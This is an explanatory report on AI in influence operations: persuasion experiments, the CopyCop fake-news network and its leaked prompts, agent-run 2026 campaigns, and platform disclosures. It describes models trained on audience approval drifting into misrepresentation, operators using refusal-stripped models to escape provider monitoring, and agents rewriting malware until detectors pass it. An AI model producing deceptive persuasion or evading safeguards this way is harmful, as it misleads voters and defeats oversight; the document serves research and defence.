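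Lin's team also scored the chatbots' statements for accuracy. According to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, the median score was 90 out of 100, and accuracy did not predict how persuasive a conversation was. Chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates were less accurate in all three countries. The same pattern appeared when the team had 12 other models write opening replies for the US experiment.

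Some low scores reflect bias rather than falsehood. For example, the model that did the scoring gave zero to a paragraph praising Kamala Harris's transparency, mainly because it was subjective and one-sided. The partisan difference is probably still real, because 801 Democrats and Republicans broadly agreed with a sample of the scores.

### Models trained to win over an audience

All of these chatbots had instructions to persuade. A company might instead train a model on whatever sells, without asking it to mislead anyone. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) simulated this with two small open-weight models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign statements for real congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, played an audience of 20 people with different personalities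 and chose one text from each pair. El and Zou then trained each model on the chosen texts, and in one version also on the reasons the audience gave.

Another model, GPT-4o, compared each text with the original product description, biography or article and flagged misrepresentation or disinformation. The table gives the results for training that included the audience's reasons. A win rate of 50 percent would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

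| Task | Model | Win rate against the untrained model | Texts flagged before training | Texts flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

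The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media, refers to a rise from 1.7 to 4.8 percent. Two other comparisons in its summary combine results from different training runs. For sales, the 6.3 percent gain and the 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing come from two ways of training Llama. For elections, the gain in votes comes from Llama and the increase in disinformation comes from Qwen.

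Flagged texts became more common in five of the six rows, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. After training, one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78. In the sixth row, Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate, so the trade-off is not inevitable.

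The false claims can't explain most of the improvement. Llama's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 points, while the share of flagged pitches rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional flagged pitch had turned a loss into a win, those pitches would explain only about a twentieth of the gain. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation explains at most about two fifths of the gain. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, most of the false claims look like a by-product of training, much as in the UK study.

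El and Zou tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales text in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent). This confirms that training made the text more appealing, for one model and one task. It does not show how customers would respond to the errors, since neither the simulated buyers nor the human judges had to use the product, return it or leave a bad review. Returns and bad reviews would make errors hurt the seller more. A seller who trained a model on those reactions might get a more accurate one, but training on clicks alone would leave most of them out.

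### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of whether truth gives a persuader an advantage, because most of them are false. Earlier work had found that talking with a language model reduced people's belief in them, apparently because the model supplied a lot of relevant evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether these conversations could also increase belief. Across four studies, 3,996 Americans each named a theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. A fact-check classified 91 percent of the theories as false.

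The first three studies used GPT-4o:

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when it argued for the theory (points) | Fall in belief when it argued against (points) | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

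In the first two studies, the model promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them. Participants rated its arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than its arguments against them. But debunking produced more very large changes. When the model had no safeguards, 16 percent of people moved at least 40 points away from a theory, while 7 percent moved that far toward one.

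Instructing the model to be accurate cut the promotional effect by almost two thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15 percent of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory and often argued against it. In those conversations, belief fell by 14.4 points on average. When the model did argue for the theory, it kept 64 percent of the standard model's effect while making few false claims, by emphasizing suggestive facts and leaving out context. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, which means using true statements to mislead. An editor who checked each claim separately would approve most of that text.

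Whether a persuader needs false claims therefore seems to depend on the conclusion being argued for. On most policy questions, both sides have true facts to cite, and the UK study found no benefit from inaccurate claims. For theories that are mostly false, ruling out false claims reduced the persuasive effect by about a third, even when the model cooperated. That figure is approximate because the model may have cooperated more readily on theories that are easier to defend.

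Neither result is evidence that text has to be true to persuade. There is much stronger evidence that it has to seem informative. In the UK, persuasion tended to increase with the number of claims, and removing facts made the chatbots in Canada and Poland much less persuasive. Readers can rarely check claims in the middle of a conversation, so a false claim can persuade them as a true one would until someone corrects it.

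Models that made more false claims were not more persuasive either. The fourth study let four of the most capable models at the time invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the theories by 23.2 points with 41 percent of its claims false, Grok 4 by 20.9 points with 82 percent false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1 points with 89 percent false. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

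Two other findings suggest limits to what false text can achieve. In the first two studies, belief fell below its starting point when a second conversation immediately corrected the false claims. Readers of a covert campaign are unlikely to get such a prompt correction. The fourth study also asked people to write a social media post about the theory and say how likely they were to share it. Debunking lowered the proportion willing to post in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points. Promoting the theory raised it by less than 9 points with any of the four models, and none of the increases was statistically significant. False text may therefore be less effective in campaigns that depend on readers to pass it on.

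### How laboratory effects compare with real ones

These measurements all come from surveys and online experiments, where people see the text because researchers ask them to. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect of ordinary political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice. The chatbots had a larger effect, but participants in the election experiments had agreed to take part and knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Outside a study, people can ignore a chatbot or close the window, and they also hear from the other side.

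Suppose, purely for illustration, that one in twenty of the people a campaign contacts would hold a nine-minute conversation about politics, and that each conversation shifts opinion by the UK study's average of 9.4 points. The average shift among everyone contacted would then be about half a point. In the UK study, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month, which would leave about 0.2 points. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear how many people would sustain such conversations voluntarily.

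*Generative propaganda* comes closer to real conditions because it tested articles that a Russian-linked website had published, but it too measured their persuasiveness in a survey.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions, and found AI more persuasive than the experts. It also cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to converse with the public. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) applied the debunking method to conspiracy theories about events still in progress, when a model has fewer established facts to use.

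Readers' views of the source also affect how persuasive a text is. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, published in October 2026, ChatGPT was instructed not to fabricate evidence and tried to correct misconceptions about economics. It was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased, which suggests that a covert campaign would also become less persuasive if readers learned who was behind it.

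## The CopyCop network of fake news sites

Storm-1516 is a pro-Russian influence operation that has spread invented stories about Ukraine and its Western supporters since August 2023. Many of the stories appear on CopyCop, a network of websites that pose as local newspapers, political parties or fact-checkers. Most of the text on these sites is real news that a language model has rewritten with a political slant. The operators have left many of the model's notes and instructions in the published articles, so investigators know unusually well how the text was made.

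In May 2025 VIGINUM, the foreign-interference unit of France's defence and security secretariat, attributed 77 campaigns to Storm-1516 and at least 293 sites to CopyCop. It said John Mark Dougan, a former US police officer living in Russia, set up and maintains the sites. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future's Insikt Group, counted over 300 new sites by September of that year. Insikt Group judged that Dougan very likely runs them with support from a Moscow think tank and the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. In 2024 Dougan acknowledged owning several of the sites but denied that they were part of a Russian operation.

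### From copying to rewriting

One early site, DCWeekly, had been running for two years before it adopted a language model. In *Generative propaganda*, Morgan Wack and colleagues compared its articles from before and after the change, using 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until September the site copied articles word for word, mostly from the right-wing US site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and often replaced the original outlet's name with its own. From September 20 the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched articles from other outlets, now mainly Fox News and Russian state media. One article from that day included the sentence "This article has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model."

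After the switch, daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Output had slumped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues compared against the busier months before the slump. They could not rule out that the operators made other changes at the same time. Leaked notes show that the operators also had the model score articles for importance, apparently to help choose which ones to rewrite.

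The evidence that DCWeekly covered a wider range of topics is weaker. A statistical model described each article as a mix of 28 topics. The average entropy of these mixes, which is higher when an article is spread over more topics, rose from 0.29 to 0.45. But this measures variety within each article, so a site that ran one article on each of the 28 topics would score zero if every article kept to its topic. The change of sources is better evidence. Copying had limited DCWeekly to outlets that already had the slant it wanted, while a language model could add that slant to mainstream news and translate Russian reports. Coverage of guns and crime also increased, even after allowing for the wars in Ukraine and Israel, though perhaps not by design.

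To test persuasiveness, Wack and colleagues showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the articles' claims. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. People at RT and other outlets had written the older articles, so the model's rewrites were about as persuasive as professional partisan writing, at least on this subject.

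DCWeekly was already copying articles at almost no cost, so the language model did not replace a staff of writers. Rewriting the articles let the site use more sources and publish text that a search engine could not trace to the original. The operators probably did little review of the copied articles either, so they may never have had a human check to drop.

### Instructions left in the text

By March 2024 about a dozen other sites in the network had published more than 19,000 articles. According to Recorded Future's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024), each site appeared to post automatically every 60 minutes. More than 90 articles on one site contained the same prompt, an instruction to rewrite a French news story from a conservative position, against President Macron's liberal policies and in favour of working-class citizens. A note in another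 article listed Republicans, Trump and Russia as those who should look good, and Democrats, Biden and large corporations as those who should look bad. Recorded Future also found many signs that the operators were using OpenAI's models.

The network later moved to models it ran itself. VIGINUM, citing documents obtained by the Washington Post, writes that Western hosting companies blocked several of Dougan's sites around the start of 2024, and that he may then have asked the think tank and the GRU for help with a new server for the sites and the AI tools. At a Moscow round table in January 2025, Dougan complained that Western models were biased and said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to retrain them. He also mentioned an "uncensored" version of Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. Recorded Future named two likely candidates, both small versions of Llama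 3 that other developers had modified not to refuse requests. It inferred this partly from a leaked note in which the model gave its knowledge cutoff date, which models often get wrong. A script visible in a television interview with Dougan is firmer evidence that he was running models locally.

Running its own models freed the network from monitoring by AI companies, but probably lowered the quality of the output and the share that was usable. Recorded Future argues that removing a model's refusals can also make it worse at following instructions, and that this made mistakes more likely. In some cases the sites published model output that described the source text as unclear and included a request for more context. There is no sign that the operators added a human check.

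### A forensic study of 2,646 articles

The most detailed study of the network's text so far is *Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026). It compares 2,646 French articles, published on 84 CopyCop sites between December 2024 and December 2025, with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from 12 titles belonging to the newspaper group SIPA Ouest-France. Four of the authors work for the group, and the campaign had impersonated its main paper.

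They had a language model, Qwen3.6, search each article for traces of the generation process. It found at least one on 50 of the 84 sites and sorted the affected articles into three groups:

- In 115 articles, the model commented on its task, for example by noting that the original article did not mention Macron.
- In 81 articles, mostly on one site, the model adopted a persona, often an expert with over 30 years of experience.
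- In 42 articles, English appeared in the French text. One example, an invitation to subscribe by email, is also standard wording on website forms, so the site's template may have produced it.

One article, about Jeffrey Epstein's associate Ghislaine Maxwell, opened with the model's checklist of whether it had followed ten instructions. The model had to extract an article, rewrite it in French, and change it while keeping its substance and characters. It also had to leave out other media, condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military leadership, dwell on France's economic problems if the source mentioned them, write favorably about Putin, and add only people mentioned in the source.

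According to the model's note, it had condemned Macron directly, but the article never mentions him. An editor would have caught both the leaked note and the ignored political instruction. The article also rejects conspiracy theories about Epstein while repeating antisemitic insinuations about who was behind him, which Icard and colleagues say gives such texts a false air of impartiality. Another article makes the absurd claim that Macron's government worsened the economy by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles.

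Several differences between the two collections fit the checklist:

| Measure | CopyCop | Ouest-France group | Related instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences containing a quotation | .11 | .32 | Leave out other media |
| Objectivity score (factual markers such as names and dates, relative to opinion markers) | .55 | .74 | Condemn Macron, Zelensky and Ukraine's military |
| Articles sharing more than half their sentences with another | about 10% | 2.5% | Extract and rewrite existing articles |

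The comparison can't isolate the effect of the instructions, because the collections also differ in authorship, purpose and number of outlets. Goldstein and colleagues had expected that with language models, investigators would no longer have repeated text as a clue, but the network repeated text four times as often as the newspapers did.

Icard and colleagues also tested the attribution to Llama. Their test relied on the fact that language models tend to make fewer changes when they rewrite machine-written text than when they rewrite human text. All three Llama 3 models they tried changed the CopyCop articles less than the newspaper articles. But the difference was largest for Mistral, a model from another company, so the test supports the attribution to Llama but doesn't rule out other models.

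### Why leaks point to missing human checks

A person who opened the Maxwell article would have seen the checklist before the headline. Other leaks are less obvious, but there are too many for a careful review to have missed. The 115 articles with comments on the task are 4.3 percent of the collection. If an editor had read every article and deleted nine out of ten such comments, the model would have had to include them in more than 40 percent of its drafts. It is much more likely that nobody read most of these articles before publication.

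The exact rate is uncertain. Icard and colleagues used a single model for detection and did not compare its results with human judgments. Their collection also contains only what was still online when they gathered it. A leak is strong evidence that no one checked the article it appears in, but someone may have checked other articles. The absence of leaks doesn't show whether anyone checked an article, since models usually produce text without them.

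### What the errors cost the operators

The review rule from the first section gives a rough idea of how much a leak would have to cost before checking paid. The three groups total 238 articles, or 9 percent of the collection. If a one-minute check costs 7 cents, as before, and catches 90 percent of leaks, it pays when a leak costs the operator more than about 80 cents. Someone who reads French well might cost $20 an hour instead of $4, which raises the threshold to about $4. By either figure, the operators acted as if a leak cost them very little. Carelessness is probably also part of the explanation, because an automatic search for phrases such as "AI language model" would have been even cheaper and caught some of the leaks.

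The leaks helped investigators date DCWeekly's switch to AI and identify the prompts, some of the sources and the likely models. But investigators had other ways to find the sites. In 2024 Recorded Future connected them through shared security certificates, page designs and hosting, and VIGINUM also relied on similarities in how the operators registered and set up the domains.

The operators kept publishing after the network was exposed. Recorded Future published its first report on the network on May 9, 2024, and the operators registered 120 new websites between May 10 and 12, according to the company's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024). All 84 sites in the French study have since shut down, but the collection holds a median of 25 articles per site, so each closure removed little text. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind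 Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 Storm-1516 campaigns against Armenia since the spring of 2025.

VIGINUM observed that from January 2024 the operators hid their hosting better and stopped repeating errors that public reports had described. But notes from the model kept appearing in articles throughout 2025. This suggests that the operators cared more about hiding their servers than hiding their use of AI, though they may have found the servers easier to fix.

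The EU sanctioned Dougan in December 2025, and Russia gave him a state decoration the same month, according to The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks*. The sanctions were a response to the whole operation, so we can infer little from them about the cost of a leaked prompt. CopyCop's leaks seem to have cost far less than the $500 per exposed post in the first section's invented example, because a leak rarely exposed more than one site and the operators could replace sites quickly.

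### Which stories people read, and who made them

Few people seem to have read the rewritten news. In June 2024 Recorded Future found that the network's AI-generated articles got little attention on social media. Of 35 US-themed sites it identified in April 2025, only six had carried one of the operation's own stories or been mentioned on social media by September. The operators track visits with software they host themselves, so outsiders mostly have to judge readership from social media.

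The rewritten articles mainly make a site look like a working newspaper, so that an invented story seems to come from a real outlet. Alliance4Europe described the same arrangement in the operation's campaign against Moldova's ruling party. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* describes a French case in which the operators stole a reporter's identity and published 91 fake articles under his name to lend credibility to a single story linking Macron to Epstein. The story got over a million views before the site shut down later the same day. An error in one of the 91 supporting articles would have mattered only to someone who looked up the reporter's earlier work.

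The invented stories reached far more people. A video falsely accusing Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for US vice president in 2024, of sexual assault got more than five million views on X in under 24 hours. Members of the US Congress repeated a false claim that Zelensky had bought two yachts. These examples don't show how many people believed the stories. X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen, and VIGINUM thinks the operators paid some of the accounts that spread the stories.

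People did much of the work on these stories. Recorded Future believes the Moscow think tank prepared most of them and Dougan wrote some. VIGINUM estimates that more than half of the 77 campaigns used recruits to record a voice-over, play a whistleblower or appear in a staged scene. One woman who posed as a Cartier employee in New York was apparently a student who had lived in St Petersburg. From at least February 2024, the operators also used AI to create synthetic voices and fake faces for these stories.

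These stories contained errors even though people had worked on them. Many actors in the French and English videos had strong Eastern European accents, and a forged page from The Independent was dated later than the video that showed it. The more important stories did not always get a final check either. In June 2025 a CopyCop site called Silver City News published an "exclusive" claiming that leaked NATO documents predicted a huge Russian attack. The article ended with the model's notes on its rewrite, including a remark that the tone was "objective and factual". Other pro-Russian outlets, including a site in the Pravda network, spread the story anyway.

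Distribution also depended on people, and it cost much more than the text. One X user admitted taking $100 to post a video about illegal voting by Haitians, and the news site The South African acknowledged receiving about 620 euros for an article claiming that Germany would take in 1.9 million Kenyan workers. At the 0.1 cents per short post estimated earlier, $100 would pay for 100,000 generated posts. This difference in cost helps explain why the operators automated the text before the distribution, although in some 2026 campaigns AI agents also run the accounts.

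## Influence campaigns run by AI agents in 2026

CopyCop automated most of its articles, but people still acted in its videos and took money to spread them. In 2026 some operators used AI agents for distribution as well. An agent is a language model connected to software tools that let it carry out a series of actions itself, such as opening an account, reading posts and replying to them. If nobody approves the replies, they are unchecked output, meaning generated text that reaches its audience with no human check.

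Two years earlier, operators had used language models for separate tasks. When OpenAI published its first report on influence operations in May 2024, Michigan Public (2024) wrote that operators in Russia, China, Iran and Israel had used the company's tools to generate comments in several languages, make up names and biographies for fake accounts, create images and debug code. Presumably people still put the results together and posted them.

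### The campaigns The New York Times reported

*Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, The New York Times, 18 September 2026) reported that operators in Iran, China and Israel had built agents on open-weight Chinese models and deployed hundreds of them. US officials and security researchers said the agents created networks of fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok by themselves and quickly filled them with false posts about politics and current events. The officials, who spoke anonymously, called it one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign, including coordinating what the accounts posted. People who knew about the campaigns described them as crude.

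Investigators concluded that the Iranian and Chinese campaigns had state backing, and traced two Israeli campaigns to private companies. According to a reprint of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), the Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans living in major cities. They spread memes and anti-Republican views, and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. The accounts had nearly 80,000 followers in the first half of the year. The follower count is weak evidence of influence, since people may follow a meme account because it is funny, and some followers may be fake.

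One of the Israeli campaigns used agents that IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group, built on the Chinese model DeepSeek. The agents commented on posts about Israel's coming national election, sometimes supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and sometimes opposing him. A US official said they had created thousands of accounts, but the company's co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the newspaper that IntelEye had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them over to autonomous agents, and that only about 1,000 worked (The Jerusalem Post, 2026). The agents left comments to boost engagement and were not very successful. Sellek called the project defensive research and denied that the company runs influence campaigns.

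Sellek had a reason to play down the campaign's effect. But the statement that agents controlled the accounts is the best evidence of unchecked output in any of these cases, because it comes from the operator rather than an anonymous official. Accounts were also still a serious expense. If nine in ten don't work, each working account costs ten times the purchase price, however cheap the text is.

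The campaign could tolerate most errors. Its comments argued both for and against the same politician, so hardly any comment could be off-message, and a false or clumsy one could still provoke replies. The error most likely to harm IntelEye was one that revealed a machine was writing, and even then IntelEye might have lost only one of its accounts.

### Meta's evidence on automated networks

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026), published in August, describes the covert networks that the owner of Facebook and Instagram removed, mostly in the first half of the year. Meta found that every one of them used generative AI, which about a year earlier had been an occasional tactic of the best-funded operators. The finding covers everything from a single generated profile photo to a fully automated production line, so it does not show how many of these networks had stopped checking their output.

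The clearest case of automation was a commercial operation based in Israel, which Meta believes worked for several clients. It ran Pages and Instagram accounts that posed as local news sources, religious organisations and activists in countries including France, Togo and Australia. Clusters of automated fake accounts then commented on those posts. The operators had connected the fake accounts to an AI company's service, which mass-produced comments to fit each post. Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. It concluded that such systems can produce and distribute content with "minimal human intervention per unit of output".

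The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". The main accounts, or mothers, carried the message and built an audience. The comments were meant to make the main accounts look popular so that the platform would show them to more people. A comment can do that without being true or persuasive. The arrangement therefore put the automated text where a mistake would do the least damage, although Meta does not say how the operators wrote or checked the posts on the main accounts. However, a group of fake accounts that all comment on the same page can lead investigators to that page.

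The networks' followings varied enormously:

| Network | Accounts following its Pages | Accounts following it on Instagram | Use of AI that Meta describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, several countries | 32,500 | 248,000 | Automated comments |
| France and Spain, aimed at France and Africa | 184,200 | 5,400 | No details given |
| Iran, aimed at the US | None reported | 79,400 | Some of the content |
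| Iran, aimed mainly at Azerbaijan | 23,600 | 77,200 | Images, and videos with invented characters |
| Russia, aimed at Armenia | 9,600 | 10,400 | Profile photos and matching videos |
| Ukraine and Bulgaria, aimed at Europe and the US | None reported | 500 | Articles |
| Russia, aimed mainly at France | 200 | 200 | Photos and videos of invented experts, with supporting text or graphics |

These figures count accounts, and Meta does not say how many of the followers were real people. Networks that used more AI did not have more followers. The Russian network in the last row used AI for nearly every part of its invented experts and spent about $6,400 on advertising, yet it had at most about 400 followers. The network run from France and Spain, which Meta linked to freelancers probably working for Russians, spent $21,400. It first ran patriotic advertisements without political content to attract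 a real audience, then put political posts in people's feeds.

The Iranian network aimed at the US resembles the one The New York Times described, in that its accounts also posed as Americans, tagged journalists and politicians, and posted anti-Republican content. But neither Meta nor the newspaper says the two are the same campaign, and Meta does not mention agents in describing the network. Elsewhere in the report, Meta says it had not yet seen the people it tracks use agents "extensively at scale". This is consistent with the newspaper's account of a few crude campaigns, some of which may have been active mainly on other platforms or after Meta's reporting period.

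Meta's report also shows that submitting large numbers of advertisements can achieve little when the platform blocks them. Doppelganger, a Russian campaign that Meta has tracked since 2022, tries to run many crude advertisements with a few words on an image. Meta says it typically blocks them before anyone sees them. The campaign went silent for over a month early in 2026 and then returned with the same tactics, while the organisations behind it started several smaller and more varied campaigns. An operator may reasonably decide not to proofread such advertisements, since they will probably never appear.

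### Fake journalists and a fake think tank

Other operations in 2026 still depended heavily on people. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, describes two, one Iranian and one Russian. Both used ChatGPT, and OpenAI banned their accounts.

The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and pitched articles about the US–Iran conflict to online publications under their names. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles under these names in roughly a dozen outlets, one of which had almost two million Facebook followers (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT to improve long articles and draft pitches to editors. They also had it write batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies.

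Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the operation's articles category 4 and its comments category 2, on a scale from 1 to 6 that measures how far content spreads beyond an operation's own accounts. The articles rated higher partly because the scale gives a higher category to content that crosses from social media into news outlets. The scale does not measure whether readers changed their minds. A placement also doesn't always mean that an editor approved the article. One of the seven posted in the community section of the US site Daily Kos, where staff do not review posts before they appear.

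The invented journalists published about 14 articles each between July 2025 and October 2026, or less than one a month, compared with CopyCop's one an hour per site. At that pace, human checks cost little compared with the value of the placements they protect. Suppose that an editor who costs $20 an hour spends half an hour on each article, that one article in a hundred contains a mistake that would expose its supposed author, and that the editor catches 90 percent of such mistakes. By the review rule in the first section, checking pays if an exposure costs the operation more than about $1,100. If exposure wastes the equivalent of a journalist's 14 placements, checking pays as long as each placement is worth more than about $80. The South African says it received several times that for its Storm-1516 article.

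This calculation explains why such an operation would keep people involved, but the Iranian operators may not have reasoned this way. They may have needed help with their English. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped them write in language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

The Russian operation employed real people through the Social Research Center, a research organisation it ran that recruited staff in Latin America. OpenAI believes that these staff did their research in good faith, without knowing they were working for Russians, and that they wrote much of what the center published. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, but also to create fake leaked documents and write scripts for audio recordings.

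In May 2026, the operators claimed to have posed as a regional education office in Lima and told Peruvian schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a controversial Ukrainian nationalist. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. It placed the operation in category 5 for its spread, higher than any other it had disrupted, though it mostly did not see its models producing the campaign's content.

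Writing the internal reports may also have been a use that tolerates errors. OpenAI found that the operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. A superior who can't check such claims may be satisfied with a fluent report, and the writer faces no consequences for a false claim until someone discovers it.

A second fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, was much less careful. It belonged to the Russian network with about 200 followers on each of Meta's platforms, which Meta found after OpenAI shared information. The institute claimed on its website to have experts such as Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama. OpenAI reviewed 36 articles linked to these experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some were years old, and others were attributed to the wrong authors. Anyone could have discovered the copying by searching for a sentence online.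 Two institutes are too few to show that careful work caused the difference in reach, but the comparison fits the idea that errors harm a campaign more when its audience includes journalists and officials, who may check a source before they use it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse of the company's Claude models that it stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The researcher Renée DiResta describes two of the propaganda cases in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026). In one, propagandists working for the Iranian state had Claude write a doctrine for influence campaigns and help plan the funeral of the Supreme Leader. In the other, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce articles in bulk. Officials presumably read a doctrine or a funeral plan before acting on it. It is less clear whether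 anyone checked the articles, because the former editor had the experience to check Claude's drafts but may have used Claude to avoid that work.

Anthropic's hacking cases suggest that the risk of serious errors does not always keep human checks in place. A Russian espionage group used agents to monitor whether security products detected its malware. When one did, the agents rewrote the malware and retested it until it passed. Detection is a serious failure for spies, but software can test for it, so a machine check replaced the human one. Propagandists have no equally reliable way to test whether an editor will believe that an invented journalist is real.

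OpenAI considered its two October cases closely similar to complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier. Recorded Future (2026) similarly concluded that AI had almost certainly improved Iran's tactics without fundamentally changing its strategy. But OpenAI can observe only people who use its own models. The operators in the New York Times article ran open-weight models, which no company monitors, and operators who want full automation have the most reason to do the same. AI companies' reports therefore probably overstate how often people stay involved in influence campaigns.

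### Whether more text reaches more people

Some researchers doubt that automation matters much, whether or not anyone checks the output. In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown, because the internet already held far more misinformation than people read, and a small group who actively looked for it did most of the reading. If attention and demand are the limit, most additional misinformation goes unread. They also argued that better quality would make little difference, because producers could already make convincing fakes and the people who want misinformation are not very demanding.

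Much of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Hardly anyone reacted to the Iranian operators' comments, and Sellek said that IntelEye's agents had little success. OpenAI has now exposed 30 covert operations, and Bot Mutiny reports that those that get into real news outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. News outlets give an operation an audience, which a language model cannot generate.

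Some experienced operators also seem to have stopped relying on volume. Two Six Technologies, a US contractor, trained machine-learning models to identify fake pro-Russian and pro-Chinese accounts on X and analysed their posts from 2024 to 2026. It concluded that the operators were probably using AI to improve their content rather than to produce more of it. The accounts roughly halved their posting over the period while using more images and languages, according to VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online*. This suggests that a shortage of text had not been limiting them, since AI would have made it easier to post more.

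The main reply is that agents can supply more than text. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in Science in 2026, Daniel Thilo Schroeder and colleagues warn of swarms of AI personas that keep their identities over time, coordinate with each other and adjust to how people respond. A swarm could join a community and make a fringe opinion look widely shared. People often judge what is normal or acceptable by what others around them seem to think, so this might change the demand for misinformation, even if no single post were especially persuasive and few people went looking for it.

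The Israeli comment network used a simple form of this method, since its automated accounts existed to make the main accounts look popular. The main accounts had a large following on Instagram, but Meta doesn't say how much of it came from the fake comments, or whether anyone's opinions changed. The campaigns in the New York Times article automated more stages, but officials called them crude. Agents could plausibly do what the swarm argument describes, but nobody has yet shown it working on a real population. DiResta's assessment in October 2026 was that AI can increase both the quantity and the quality of influence campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether they influence public opinion.

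Even if Simon, Altay and Mercier are right about readers, operators may still automate their campaigns. When almost nobody sees a comment, a mistake in it does the operator almost no harm, and the comment costs almost nothing to produce. Low attention is therefore a reason to skip human checks, and a campaign can be fully automated even if it is ineffective.

Governments also want such systems, for reasons separate from readers' demand for misinformation. In August 2025 The Intercept reported on a document in which US Special Operations Command listed technology it wanted for influencing foreign audiences, including systems of AI agents that could increase the scale of its operations. The document shows that at least one large buyer expected volume and speed to be useful, but not that the military built or used such a system. Buyers may also have trouble judging what they get for their money,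 particularly if the people running a campaign exaggerate its success, as the Russian operators in Latin America did.

### Detection by behaviour

Language models can word every post differently, but Meta says this has not defeated its main detection method, which looks for deceptive and coordinated behaviour whatever the accounts post. It found the networks in its August report through their behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts, all of which are hard to hide completely, even with AI.

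Two networks behaved in ways that better writing would not have hidden. The operators of a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write unique articles for a set of fake local news sites, but one group of their accounts posted identical messages within a very short time of each other, a sign of automatic scripts. In a Russian network aimed at Hungary's election, the operators created Pages months in advance, let them look like ordinary news sources, and then renamed them simultaneously just before the campaign began.

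Some of this behaviour is hard to give up because the operation depends on it. Accounts that exist to promote one page have to interact with that page. They also need phone numbers, devices and internet connections, which an operator has to buy or share among them. An agent can vary the timing of its posts and make each account act differently, but accounts that stop coordinating altogether no longer amplify anything.

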